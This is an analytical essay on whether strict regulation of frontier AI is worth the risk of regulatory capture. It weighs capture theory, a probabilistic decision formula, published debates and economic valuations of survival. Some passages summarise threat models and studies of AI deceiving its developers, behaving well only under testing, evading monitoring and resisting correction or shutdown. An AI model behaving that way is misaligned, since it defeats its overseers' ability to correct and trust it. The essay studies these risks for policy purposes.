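# When Existential Risk Justifies Strict Regulation of Frontier AI Despite the Risk of Regulatory Capture

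## The decision and the quantities it depends on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. Some researchers believe that such models could lead to human extinction, and they want governments to have the power to stop a company from building or releasing one. Others answer that the companies would influence how governments use this power to benefit themselves, that the rules would have no effect, or that officials would guard against the wrong danger. A person can believe both that the danger is real and that the regulator is unreliable, and still has to decide whether to support a law.

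### What frontier AI is and why some researchers fear it

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Developers train foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots, on broad data and can then adapt them to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. The definition covers models that might have such capabilities, as well as those known to have them, because the capabilities can appear unexpectedly and escape notice. The paper therefore calls for rules that apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous.

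The newest definition, in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), is also based on capability. It sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power, and it includes AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. This definition is sensible but hard to write into a statute, because legislators need something they can measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists the measures they have used, mostly the number of computing operations in training or, in California's vetoed bill SB 1047, a training cost of $100 million. Any threshold determines which companies must bear the regulatory burden, so companies have reason to lobby over it.

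An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The main argument that AI could cause one starts from the fact that developers train models on a mathematical objective that captures only part of what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns to predict the next word when its developers want a helpful and accurate assistant. A model might therefore end up with aims that nobody chose.

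The argument next relies on the instrumental convergence thesis. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) explains that almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that has more resources, stays in operation and cannot be interfered with, so an agent that pursues its goals strongly enough will tend to seek all of these. Such an agent would have a reason to behave well during testing. If it also became capable enough to resist correction, its makers might not get a second chance to fix it. Another route is passive loss of control, in which people under competitive pressure hand over one decision after another until they can no longer follow the decisions well enough to step in.

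Uuk and colleagues rated 19 experimental studies on whether each measured what it set out to measure and whether the result would carry over to real use. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is not a probability but means that the evidence points that way with serious gaps. Strategic deception had the broadest support, the evidence on self-replication conflicted, and the evidence on situational awareness (whether a model knows what it is and where it is running) leaned negative. The review covers systems up to mid-2025, so it includes no models released in 2026. They also point out that nobody could responsibly run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous behaviours, so the evidence may stay weak even if the danger grows.

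*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) combines inexpensive tests of separate warning signs into a single score. Across 13 frontier models, the score had a correlation of 0.84 with how often models failed in long simulations in which they pursued harmful objectives while evading monitoring. The sample is small, and behaviour in simulations may not match behaviour in real use. But capability alone did not explain the differences in risk between models, so developers' choices may also affect it. If they do, regulation could target those choices.

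### Strict regulation and transparency rules

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons not to leave the matter to the companies. A company that spends longer on safety may lose ground to one that releases sooner, much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people, and the companies hold most of the information about their own systems.

Anderljung and colleagues set out what governments could do instead, from the weakest measure to the strongest. Officials and outside experts can agree on safety standards. Governments can require developers to register, report and disclose, and can protect whistleblowers. They can also give a supervisory authority the power to punish violations. The strongest measure is licensing, under which a company needs permission to release a model, and perhaps to train one. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft co-wrote the proposal, which raises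 the question of whose interests a licence would serve.

The important distinction in this ladder is whether the government can block a model. Transparency rules make developers publish safety plans and report incidents but do not give the government that power. Strict regulation means binding rules that can stop or delay training or release through licences, mandatory approval, or pacing, which is deliberately slowing the rate at which more capable AI appears. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives an example in which only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems, and governments could make access to large concentrations of computing power depend on compliance.

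Officials have to act on poor information, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave the public exposed. Waiting is more dangerous than usual when the risk is existential, because conclusive proof could be the catastrophe itself.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when officials make or apply policy to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. The economic theory of capture dates from 1971, when *The theory of economic regulation*, by the economist George Stigler, argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: money, control over the entry of rivals, help against substitute products (butter producers would like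 to suppress margarine), and fixed prices. He thought money was usually a poor request because new firms would enter to share it, whereas a barrier to entry keeps the gains with existing firms.

Voters put up with regulation that benefits an industry at their expense because each of them loses a little while the industry gains a lot. Stigler put the cost of American oil import quotas at $5 billion a year or more, and thought that voters would reject them in a direct and informed vote. But few voters had reason to study the quotas, while refiners had every reason to. An industry can also offer a political party the two things it needs, votes and resources.

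Stigler's evidence was weaker than his language suggested. He found that in the early 1930s American states set stricter weight limits on trucks where railway hauls were short and trucks therefore threatened the railways most. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, repeat an innocent explanation, which is that states with long hauls may have fewer people per square mile, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. They add that Stigler assumed, but never showed, that what is good for the industry must be bad for the public.

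Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, accordingly set a stricter test for capture. Anyone alleging it must give a falsifiable account of the public interest, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry, and show that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused the shift. A firm that merely profits from a rule has not captured it. Carpenter and Moss also widen the idea to cover firms that work to weaken rules, which they call corrosive capture and think has been more common in recent decades. The older meaning persists in AI, where most commentators who warn of capture have in mind incumbents who welcome licences because licences keep newcomers out, as Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*

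Wei and colleagues identify 15 mechanisms of industry influence. Lobbying is the most visible. They stress that some lobbying is useful, because officials need to hear how a rule would work in practice. Influence becomes capture when it produces a policy against the public interest.

Dependence on industry expertise is harder to see, and AI is badly exposed to it. Dickinson (2026), a sceptic about technology-specific laws, describes how it happens in *Law Proofing the Future*. Officials know less than the companies about the systems and how people use them, so they ask the companies, which present their own practices as best practice. Rivals with different methods then struggle to comply. This can happen without bad faith. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, cite a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which a regulator sincerely pursues the public interest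 but still leans towards the industry because it needs the industry's knowledge. The result may still be better for the public than a ban or no rule.

Staff also move between agencies and firms, a pattern known as the revolving door. U4 (2014), an anti-corruption research centre, distinguishes officials who leave to join companies they have regulated from executives who join the agency. An official who hopes for a job at a company may regulate it leniently, while a former executive may bring the industry's outlook to the agency.

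Only large firms can afford to comply with some rules. Sam Peltzman, who formalised Stigler's theory, gives two American examples, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Established firms handle drug approval far better than small innovators do, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) calls the same effect in AI "compliance moats". Supporters of licensing can reasonably reply that training a frontier model costs so much that compliance adds only a small fraction, and that a threshold can exempt everyone else. A threshold protects small start-ups but does less for a company about to cross it, which would face the full cost just as it began to compete. By Carpenter and Moss's test, though, even this is only a side effect of the law unless the large firms worked to bring it about.

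### Four ways a strict law can turn out

| Outcome | What happens | Effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|
| It works | Officials find dangerous models and stop them, or make the developer fix them | Falls |
| It is toothless | The law is too weak, too easy to evade, or nobody enforces it | Stays the same |
| It is misdirected | Companies obey, but the law aims at the wrong danger | Stays the same, or rises if the law draws effort away from the right one |
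| It is captured | The industry, or some firms in it, bends the law to its own benefit | Can fall, stay the same or rise |

A national law may have little effect even where officials enforce it well. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that overly strict British rules might deny people in Britain the benefits of AI without much reducing the global risk, because most of the risk would come from elsewhere. A law may also target the wrong danger. It might require every developer to test whether its models can help with biological weapons when the larger danger comes from agents that evade oversight. The companies would pass the tests, but the safety staff who ran them would have less time to work on the risk from agents.

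Capture differs from the other bad outcomes because it concerns who benefits, and a law that benefits the wrong people can still make everyone safer. In Dickinson's account of California's 2018 consumer privacy law, legislators hurried the law through to head off a ballot initiative, lobbyists softened the wording, and large firms could absorb costs that small ones could not. Dickinson is skeptical of regulation, but he concedes that the law still meaningfully expanded users' rights. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture, meaning that the industry has reduced the value of the rule but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would do better to scrap the rule or replace it entirely. They suspect that strong capture is rare, but they base this mostly on American agencies, and no agency they studied licensed anything like frontier AI.

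### The decision as a formula

Moss and Carpenter subtract a rule's costs and the losses from capture from its benefits, and call capture strong when the total is so low that society would prefer something else. Their sketch relies on an observer being able to measure the benefits. Nobody can measure the benefit of preventing an extinction that has not happened, so for frontier AI the calculation has to use probabilities.

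Most of the danger at issue comes with transformative AI: AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by doing most work better than people. The quantities are these:

- **p** is the chance that transformative AI arrives in the period the law covers.
- **w** is the chance that the rules work, meaning that they lower the danger.
- **r** is how far they lower the risk of catastrophe if they do.
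- **m** is the chance that they backfire.
- **b** is how far they raise the risk if they do.
- **c** is everything the law costs, in the same units as the risk.

The case for strict regulation holds when

p(wr − mb) > c

Both r and b are changes in conditional forecasts, which here are probabilities that assume transformative AI arrives. The reduction r can never exceed the baseline risk, the probability of catastrophe without strict regulation. So someone who puts the baseline risk at 1% cannot claim that any law would reduce it by 5 percentage points. A law that slows development may also delay transformative AI beyond the end of the period. By convention, the formula keeps p at its value without the law and counts any reduction in risk from the delay as part of r.

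Toothless rules have no separate term. Their probability is 1 − w − m, and they add cost without changing the risk. Misdirected rules belong in the same group if they are harmless, but count under m if they draw effort away from the real danger. Captured rules can fall into any of the three groups. For example, a weakly captured law that still lowers the danger counts under w, with a smaller r and perhaps a larger c.

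Expressing c in units of risk makes an existing trade-off explicit. Here c is the number of percentage points of catastrophe risk a society would accept to avoid compliance bills, lost competition and delays to new medicines. People who value survival differently will set c differently, even if they agree about every fact.

Forecasters have estimated p and the baseline risk, and some researchers have tried to estimate r, but this example uses invented figures to show the arithmetic. If p = 0.5, w = 0.3, r = 0.10, m = 0.2 and b = 0.05, there is an even chance that the law is toothless. The expected reduction in risk is 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03, and the expected increase is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. Multiplying the difference by p gives 0.01. The law therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and it is worth having if its other drawbacks are less bad than that much risk.

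If m rises to 0.6 and everything else stays the same, the expected increase is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, which cancels the expected reduction and leaves no gain. Above 0.6, even a law that costs nothing makes catastrophe more likely. The break-even point comes when backfiring is twice as likely as success, because in this example backfiring does half as much harm as success does good.

By contrast, a law that capture only weakens can still reduce risk. If m is again 0.2 and lobbying cuts r from 0.10 to 0.06, the gain shrinks to 0.4 of a percentage point, and it reaches zero when r falls to about 0.033. With these invented figures, the industry could remove two thirds of the law's protective effect before the law stopped reducing risk, though the law's costs would exceed the gain sooner.

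If c is fixed, the case for strict rules gets stronger the nearer transformative AI is. But part of c grows with p. If transformative AI would bring large benefits, the expected loss from delaying it rises with the probability that it arrives. We can write c as k + pd, where k is the part that the law imposes in any case and d is the loss from delay if transformative AI is on its way. The condition becomes p(wr − mb − d) > k. In the first example, wr − mb is 0.02. If d is 0.015, delay cancels three quarters of that gain, even before k is counted. If d is 0.02 or more, no value of p justifies the law.

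## The arguments for and against, as their authors make them

People who worry about AI have argued for years, mostly in blog posts and the comments under them, over whether to trust governments with the problem. They disagree about what a government would do with the power to block a model, and about how bad it would be for governments not to have that power.

### Tabarrok's case against government control

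The economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, accepts that AI companies put the world at risk but expects governments to make matters worse. His argument has five steps:

1. Governments respond to costs and benefits that fall inside their borders and before the next election.
2. Nearly all the harm of an existential catastrophe falls outside any one country or after its current leaders have left office.
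3. So governments will mostly ignore existential risk.
4. They do have strong reasons to build AI for war and for controlling their own people, and to protect well-organised groups such as copyright holders.
5. So government control will hold back useful AI and leave the most dangerous uses alone.

He supports the first step with the examples of public debt and fossil fuel subsidies, which shift burdens onto later generations. He supports the fourth with the example of nuclear technology, where governments tightly restricted civilian power while racing each other to build weapons.

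The second step is weaker than it looks, because extinction would kill every voter and official in the country making the decision. Even a government that cared only about its own citizens would have good reason to prevent it. The point about elections applies to a danger twenty years away, which is beyond most political careers, but not to one three years away. Tabarrok also thought that no government would seriously consider rules against misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human interests. Later that year, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models, though the governor vetoed it.

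Campaigners can answer that they are trying to change what governments care about. Tabarrok replies that politics can turn even a very successful campaign against its own purpose. His example is the National Environmental Policy Act, which the American environmental movement helped bring about. The Act makes federal agencies study the effects of projects before approving them. He says it now exempts oil and gas projects but not solar or wind farms, which obstructs the move away from fossil fuels. He sees the same thing starting in AI. At a 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

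One commenter asked why anyone would rather rely on companies, which care about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that companies handle the future better than politicians do, because the price of an asset reflects the income it will bring later. A farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, since that would lower the price of the farm. But this argument assumes there will be a buyer, and extinction would leave none. In a smaller disaster, a company's owners can lose only what the company is worth, however many people it harms. Tabarrok concedes that companies' incentives are badly wrong too. His argument then supports a more modest conclusion, which seems right, that supporters of a law need some reason to think this government can improve on those incentives.

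### How rules could raise the risk of extinction

The 2023 post *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, which consists of four short stories, describes how the damage would happen in more detail than Tabarrok does.

The story about misdirected rules follows Alice, who works on a company's safety team. An imaginary federal agency won't approve a new model because it is slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings. Alice is more worried that the model may have dangerous abilities. She and a colleague have spent months looking without finding any, but she thinks the search is incomplete. Congress wrote the agency's rules before the newest techniques existed. Her manager tells her to work only on the face recognition or lose her job.

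In the next story, researchers ask the agency for computing power to run a harmless experiment on how models work internally. The agency refuses them several times but approves huge requests from AI companies and defence contractors, whose projects fit its forms and who have dealt with the government for years. The researchers had assumed that an agency would pursue the goal it was created for by Congress, though one of them points out that they would never assume this about an AI.

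The remaining two stories concern power. In one, a frightened United States shuts down its AI companies. Researchers move to India and Australia, China carries on, and within one to four years the situation is the same as before, except that the work happens in countries less interested in safety. In the other, a law requires a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Useful open models, which anyone can download and modify, become illegal. Everyone has to buy from the three largest companies, which double their profits and end up more powerful than the government.

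The post offers the stories as illustrations and doesn't assign them probabilities, though its author expects more than one of the patterns to appear if heavy regulation passes. The stories can't all count against the same law, since no law both closes the leading companies and gives them a monopoly. Alice's story also assumes that her company would have let her keep looking for dangerous abilities if the agency had left it alone. If the company would have moved her to more profitable work anyway, the rule is useless but doesn't divert any safety work.

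The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, has a longer list of ways in which a pause, or even a campaign for one, could go wrong. Several match the stories. Others are new:

- The pause exempts national security, so the work moves into the military, where fewer people can see it.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, and when it ends AI advances in a sudden jump.
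- The machinery for enforcing the pause pushes society towards totalitarianism.
- Campaigners warn of disaster, nothing happens, and nobody listens the next time.
- A temporary pause hardens into a permanent ban, and humanity never gets the benefits.

Bostrom doesn't say how likely any of these is either. Most of them concern a halt to development, so they apply less to a licence that lets a company proceed once it has shown a model is safe.

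### The case for trying anyway

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied in the comments under Tabarrok's essay. He was frustrated, because in his view supporters of regulation know perfectly well that it often misfires or ends in capture. They want to try it because "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.) Written out, the argument is:

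1. Without regulation, AGI will probably lead to catastrophe.
2. Regulation often fails, but it has a real chance of working.
3. When it fails, the result is not much worse than having no regulation.
4. So regulation is worth trying.

Kokotajlo didn't state the third premise, but the conclusion needs it, and the four stories attack exactly this point.

Some supporters argue that even bad rules slow development, a reply that appears several times under the post *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*. The post predicts that companies will pass off dangerous new models as minor updates to avoid a new round of certification, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. Commenters answered that compliance takes money and staff away from making models more capable, and that capture would at least limit the number of companies building advanced AI. One added that air travel has stayed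 very safe despite the capture that the 737 MAX affair revealed. The thread also includes the argument that capture is only a problem if we trust the companies less than the government, and nobody there had proposed a third body to do the government's job.

The claim that captured rules slow development holds only if the rules slow the companies in the lead. A licence that shuts out small competitors may leave the leaders as fast as before, with more money to spend. Kokotajlo himself thought that the rules under discussion in 2024, mostly tests of models followed by fixes, ran a high risk of turning into a "selective pause" that spared the big companies that most needed to stop. He wanted targeted rules, starting with a requirement that companies tell the public what their internal systems can do, and said he would not campaign for more AI regulation in general.

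The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) makes the fullest recent case for strict rules in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He writes in a personal capacity but works at Anthropic, one of the companies the rules would cover. He argues that safety work takes time, and that humanity may not survive if developers reach each new stage of AI before they have learned how to make it safe. He concludes that society should at least build the ability to slow down if evidence shows that it must. He writes that anyone who accepts that such scenarios are realistic and still opposes any restraint has a plan "to die" in them.

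Carlsmith considers national regulation the natural tool, because solving coordination problems is one of a state's main jobs. A company would have to convince a neutral third party that its next system was safe before going ahead. Such a rule need not concentrate much new power in the state, because the regulator would not run any AI itself, just as the Federal Aviation Administration does not build the aircraft it certifies.

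Carlsmith is more worried about other countries, but he doubts that they are bound to race. Suppose that extinction is 50% likely if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% likely if a rival does, and 10% likely if both go slowly. If the rival is rushing, you do better to rush too. If the rival is going slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, so you do better to go slowly. Both outcomes are stable, so the two sides can end up racing because each assumes the other will. Carlsmith still takes seriously the possibility that research would move abroad. Based on a 2024 estimate of how fast algorithms improve, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years if the leader stopped, and AI that does AI research could shorten this. But he thinks that a pause of a few years is feasible and that those years would be the most valuable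 ones.

### Ngo's objection, and whether the doomed should be careful

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, answered Kokotajlo in the same comments. He said that people who put the chance of doom at 10% had until recently been natural allies of people who put it above 80%. But he thought rules strong enough to satisfy the second group had a significant chance of causing an existential catastrophe themselves. They might lead to a totalitarian state, or put AI development under governments that are worse than companies at alignment, the work of making AI pursue the aims people intend. He was unsure how high that chance was, but thought it was plausibly high enough to end the alliance.

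The alliance breaks because the value of strict rules depends on the baseline risk. Rules can remove no more risk than there is, and they can only ruin futures that would otherwise have gone well, so a lower baseline means less to gain and more to lose. In an invented example, strict rules have a 30% chance of halving the baseline risk and a 10% chance of ruining half of the good futures. At a baseline of 80%, the expected gain is 0.3 × 40 = 12 percentage points and the expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1 point. At a baseline of 10%, the gain is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points and the loss is 0.1 × 45 = 4.5 points. With these figures, the rules do more good than harm only if the baseline is above 25%. Two groups can therefore agree about how governments behave and still disagree about the same law, because they estimate the baseline risk differently.

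Kokotajlo asked Ngo to name a rule that people above 80% seriously advocate and that carries such dangers. Ngo did not name one there, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since proposed a possible example, a global ban that, as Bostrom describes it, covers research into better algorithms as well as the computing infrastructure. Carlsmith thinks that the surveillance needed to be confident that nobody anywhere was doing such research would be "extremely scary in itself". Ngo's objection is strong against that proposal and much weaker against a national licensing system. Wei Dai, another commenter, whose parents lived under totalitarianism, argued instead that AGI itself makes tyranny more likely and that a pause would give people time to prevent it.

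Ngo also appealed to a principle he took from the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant, that people who believe all is lost "should try not to mess anything up". If the pessimists are right, humanity probably loses whatever they do. Their actions therefore matter most if they are wrong, and in that case drastic action would do harm.

This is a good warning, but it doesn't follow from pessimism alone. Suppose someone is 90% sure that catastrophe is nearly certain and gives the more cheerful view a 10% chance. A drastic law would add 10 points of risk if the cheerful view is right, which is 0.1 × 10 = 1 point in expectation. The law is still worth having if it removes more than about 1.1 points if the pessimistic view is right, because 0.9 × 1.1 is also about 1. So the principle applies to people who think even the strictest law would achieve almost nothing. Kokotajlo made the same point with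 a patient who will probably die without surgery, and who should often have it even though it often goes badly. Garrabrant was also warning about unilateral acts, whereas a statute has to pass a legislature full of people who don't share the pessimists' view.

### The one-year pause

Matthew Barnett, who has since argued for speeding up AI, joined the exchange on Ngo's side and argued that if AI would cure diseases and slow ageing, people will die waiting for it, which the others had not considered. Kokotajlo asked Barnett whether he would accept a pause of one year rather than ten. He guessed that a one-year pause right around the arrival of AGI would have about half the benefit of a ten-year pause and raise the chance of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points.

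Barnett replied that his own estimate of doom was not much above 10%, so hardly anything could lower it by that much. But he said a one-year pause is justified if it lowers the risk of everyone dying by more than 0.7 percentage points, because about 0.7% of the world's population died each year before the Covid-19 pandemic. He found it plausible that a pause would meet that threshold, but doubted the explanations he had heard of how it would help. Kokotajlo accepted the threshold for anyone who cares mostly about people alive today.

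The bar assumes that AI would otherwise end all of those deaths. If AI ended only a tenth of them, the bar would fall to 0.07 points. Slow clinical trials make less difference than one might expect, because delaying AI by a year delays every cure by a year. The assumption is also needed to compare those deaths with deaths from extinction. Most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would also kill children, so on an ordinary view it would take away far more years of life per person. The two kinds of death are comparable only if AI would have given old people centuries more to live.

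The bar also depends on the baseline risk. A pause causes deaths by delaying cures only if AI would have gone well, because after a catastrophe the cures would never reach anyone. If x is the chance of catastrophe once AGI arrives, the bar is roughly 0.7 × (1 − x) points.

| Baseline risk | Reduction needed from a one-year pause | Share of the baseline that must go |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.69 points | about 70% |
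| 10% | 0.63 points | about 6% |
| 50% | 0.35 points | 0.7% |
| 80% | 0.14 points | under 0.2% |

If the baseline risk is below about 0.7%, no one-year pause can pass Barnett's test, because there isn't enough risk to remove. At 1% the pause would have to remove most of the risk, but at Barnett's own estimate of 10% it would have to remove only about one sixteenth. His low estimate of doom is enough to reject Kokotajlo's figure of ten points, but it does little to show that the pause would fail his own test. Another commenter noted that Barnett's 10% was an overall estimate that included futures where nobody builds AGI, so the table should use a higher figure. Barnett's remaining objection is that he doubts waiting helps at all.

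In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) makes that doubt central to his position. He would still accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten points, and would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Both judgements are consistent with the 0.7-point threshold. But he now thinks that the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it, because aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safe through wide use, which let people find and fix faults. He adds that today's models behave well in the vast majority of conversations and that he sees no evidence that they are faking it. The argument from history holds for technologies whose failures leave survivors to learn from them. His point about current models is harder to accept, because Uuk and colleagues found in their review that strategic deception had the broadest experimental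 support of the warning signs.

Barnett also argues that AI which destroyed humanity would go on to build a civilisation of its own, so the loss would be eight billion people rather than the whole future. Anyone who counts future human generations will disagree, and will require a different reduction in AI risk to justify delay. For them, the harm of a year's delay is another year of exposure to other existential risks, such as engineered pandemics, that safe superintelligence might remove. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concluded that delay tends to reduce total risk only if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the others. Carlsmith puts these other risks at about 0.1% a year, so a year's delay has to reduce the risk from AI by only about 0.1 percentage points to be justified.

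Bostrom, who has built formal models of the trade-off for people alive today, also uses surgery as a comparison, but in his version the risky operation is building superintelligence and the disease is ordinary mortality. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who at 58 stands to lose more from delay than most people, is not persuaded. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the push for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

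### Regulating a risk that nobody can measure

All of this arithmetic assumes that the probabilities mean something. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, say that they don't. Their argument is partly about evidence and partly about what a state may do:

1. A state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
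2. A forecaster can justify a probability from the record of similar events, from a reliable theory, or from a good record of past forecasts.
3. Human extinction by AI has no similar events and no reliable theory, and past forecasts can't show who is good at predicting it.
4. So governments should not restrict AI development on the strength of such probabilities.

They contrast AI with asteroids, where astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often a large one will come. They also offer a thought experiment about judging forecasters by their past forecasts. It compares a perfect forecaster with one who is equally good except that she never gives a probability below 1%, and so badly exaggerates rare dangers. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart. The argument still allows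 governments to act, but only through policies that help even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

The law professor Matthew Tokson replied in *Lawfare* with *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He says that the first premise would invalidate a huge number of existing laws, and that governments already regulate pandemics, climate change and genetic modification without exact probabilities. When a technology carries a real chance of catastrophe that nobody can calculate, he recommends "maximin", which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He also thinks people can estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of three steps that have precedents: that someone builds superhuman AI, that it turns out misaligned, and that humanity then dies out as other species have.

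Tokson is right about the first premise, but his own proposals are weaker. Maximin favours regulation only if the worst outcome under regulation is better than the worst outcome without it, and opponents say that regulation can end in extinction too. If both policies have the same worst outcome, maximin doesn't favour either one. Multiplying the probabilities of the three parts also settles little. If reasonable people put each part anywhere from 20% to 80%, the product runs from under 1% to just over 50%. The method does show people which part they disagree about.

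Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. As a reader pointed out under their essay, it is hard to see how they know that if nobody can estimate the risk. Their demand for policies that work across a range of estimates is also lopsided, since it requires a policy to be worthwhile if the danger is small but not to be adequate if the danger is large. Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities for unique events in policy in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024).

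A government often doesn't need to know the exact probability. Under the 0.7-point threshold, someone unsure whether the baseline risk is 10% or 50% only has to judge whether a pause would remove a sixteenth of it. This doesn't help if the plausible range extends down to a fraction of 1%, where some forecasts put the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism then applies in full, and the decision depends on how much weight to give the low estimates.

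### Whether weak rules lead to strong ones

Many people who want strict regulation support transparency rules in the meantime, partly as a first step. Through registration and reporting, a government can learn who is capable of a dangerous training run, which it needs to know to stop one. Incident reports and whistleblower protection make the public more likely to hear about a frightening failure, which could create demand for stronger laws. Kokotajlo's minimum of public reporting has the more direct purpose of making a secret AGI project impossible.

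Others fear that a weak law will take the place of a strong one. Legislators may feel they have dealt with AI and move on. Bostrom warns of safety theatre, in which filling in forms crowds out real work on the danger. He also warns that a pause that comes too early could seem pointless and leave people less willing to try again. In one economic model, weak safety standards can do more harm than none. Campaigners also have limited time, although they give up little by supporting a weak bill when no stronger bill is competing with it.

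There is very little evidence on which effect is larger. Strong laws followed some weak ones but not others, and where they did, growing public concern may have produced both. The closest experiments test the "foot in the door", the idea that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. Beaman and colleagues pooled those experiments in 1983 and found mixed results, with some showing the opposite effect. The experiments also tested individuals, and a legislature under pressure from lobbyists may behave quite differently.

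Whether a weak law helps or hinders stricter regulation later probably depends more on its design than on any general tendency. A law that funds inspectors, gives them access to the companies and builds a record of incidents makes a later licensing system easier to run. A law that only requires companies to publish a document of their own choosing leaves the next legislature with almost nothing to build on, and the companies can say that regulation already exists. People who think strict rules would do more harm than good might welcome the second kind of law for that reason.

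## Economic models of what survival is worth

In the formula, c is the total of a law's drawbacks, measured in percentage points of catastrophe risk. Most of these drawbacks are monetary costs or lost output, so using the formula requires an exchange rate between money and risk. Economists derive one from what people already pay for their own safety.

### The price of a percentage point

If 10,000 people would each give up $1,000 to cut their risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to save, on average, one life. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. American agencies use this value to judge rules on road safety and pollution, and they estimate it mainly from the extra wages that employers pay for dangerous work.

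The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied this rate to extinction by AI:

1. A life counts for $10 million.
2. A person should therefore be willing to pay 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to avoid a 1% risk of death.
3. American GDP is about $85,000 a person, so this is more than a whole year's output.
4. The payment protects all the years a person has left, perhaps 40, and people can spread it out. If the danger falls within the next two decades, $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, a little under 6% of GDP. Jones puts it at 5%.

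This calculation counts only people alive today. Extinction would kill all of them, so avoiding each percentage point of extinction risk is worth about 1.2 years of GDP. The hypothetical law in the first section, which lowered the risk by one point, could cost the United States $1.65 trillion a year for twenty years and still be worthwhile. Compliance costs for a few AI developers will be far lower. At this valuation, a law that works is too expensive only if it prevents a great deal of the benefit AI would have brought.

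Jones compares the sum with the nearly 4% of GDP that the United States gave up in response to Covid-19, which killed roughly 0.3% of the population. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. The comparison suits regulation better than research spending, because most of the cost of Covid was activity that people gave up, as most of the cost of a strict AI law would be. Jones concedes that the comparison doesn't show 4% was the right amount. A model he built with two colleagues in 2020 implied that Americans should have been willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid a death rate of 0.44%. Americans also gave up the 4% when they could see the deaths, and they may not pay as much to prevent something that might never happen.

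The $100,000 is the value per person of eliminating the entire 1% risk with certainty. A measure that removes a tenth of that risk is worth $10,000 a person. A law that costs 1% of GDP a year for twenty years, or $17,000 a person, has to cut the risk by about 0.17 percentage points to justify its cost.

Jones also built a fuller model in which safety spending has diminishing returns. His central case assumes a 1% risk and assumes that spending can remove at most half of it, with a whole year's GDP removing a quarter. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. When he drew the uncertain numbers at random ten million times, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the draws, because the risk was too small or the spending did too little.

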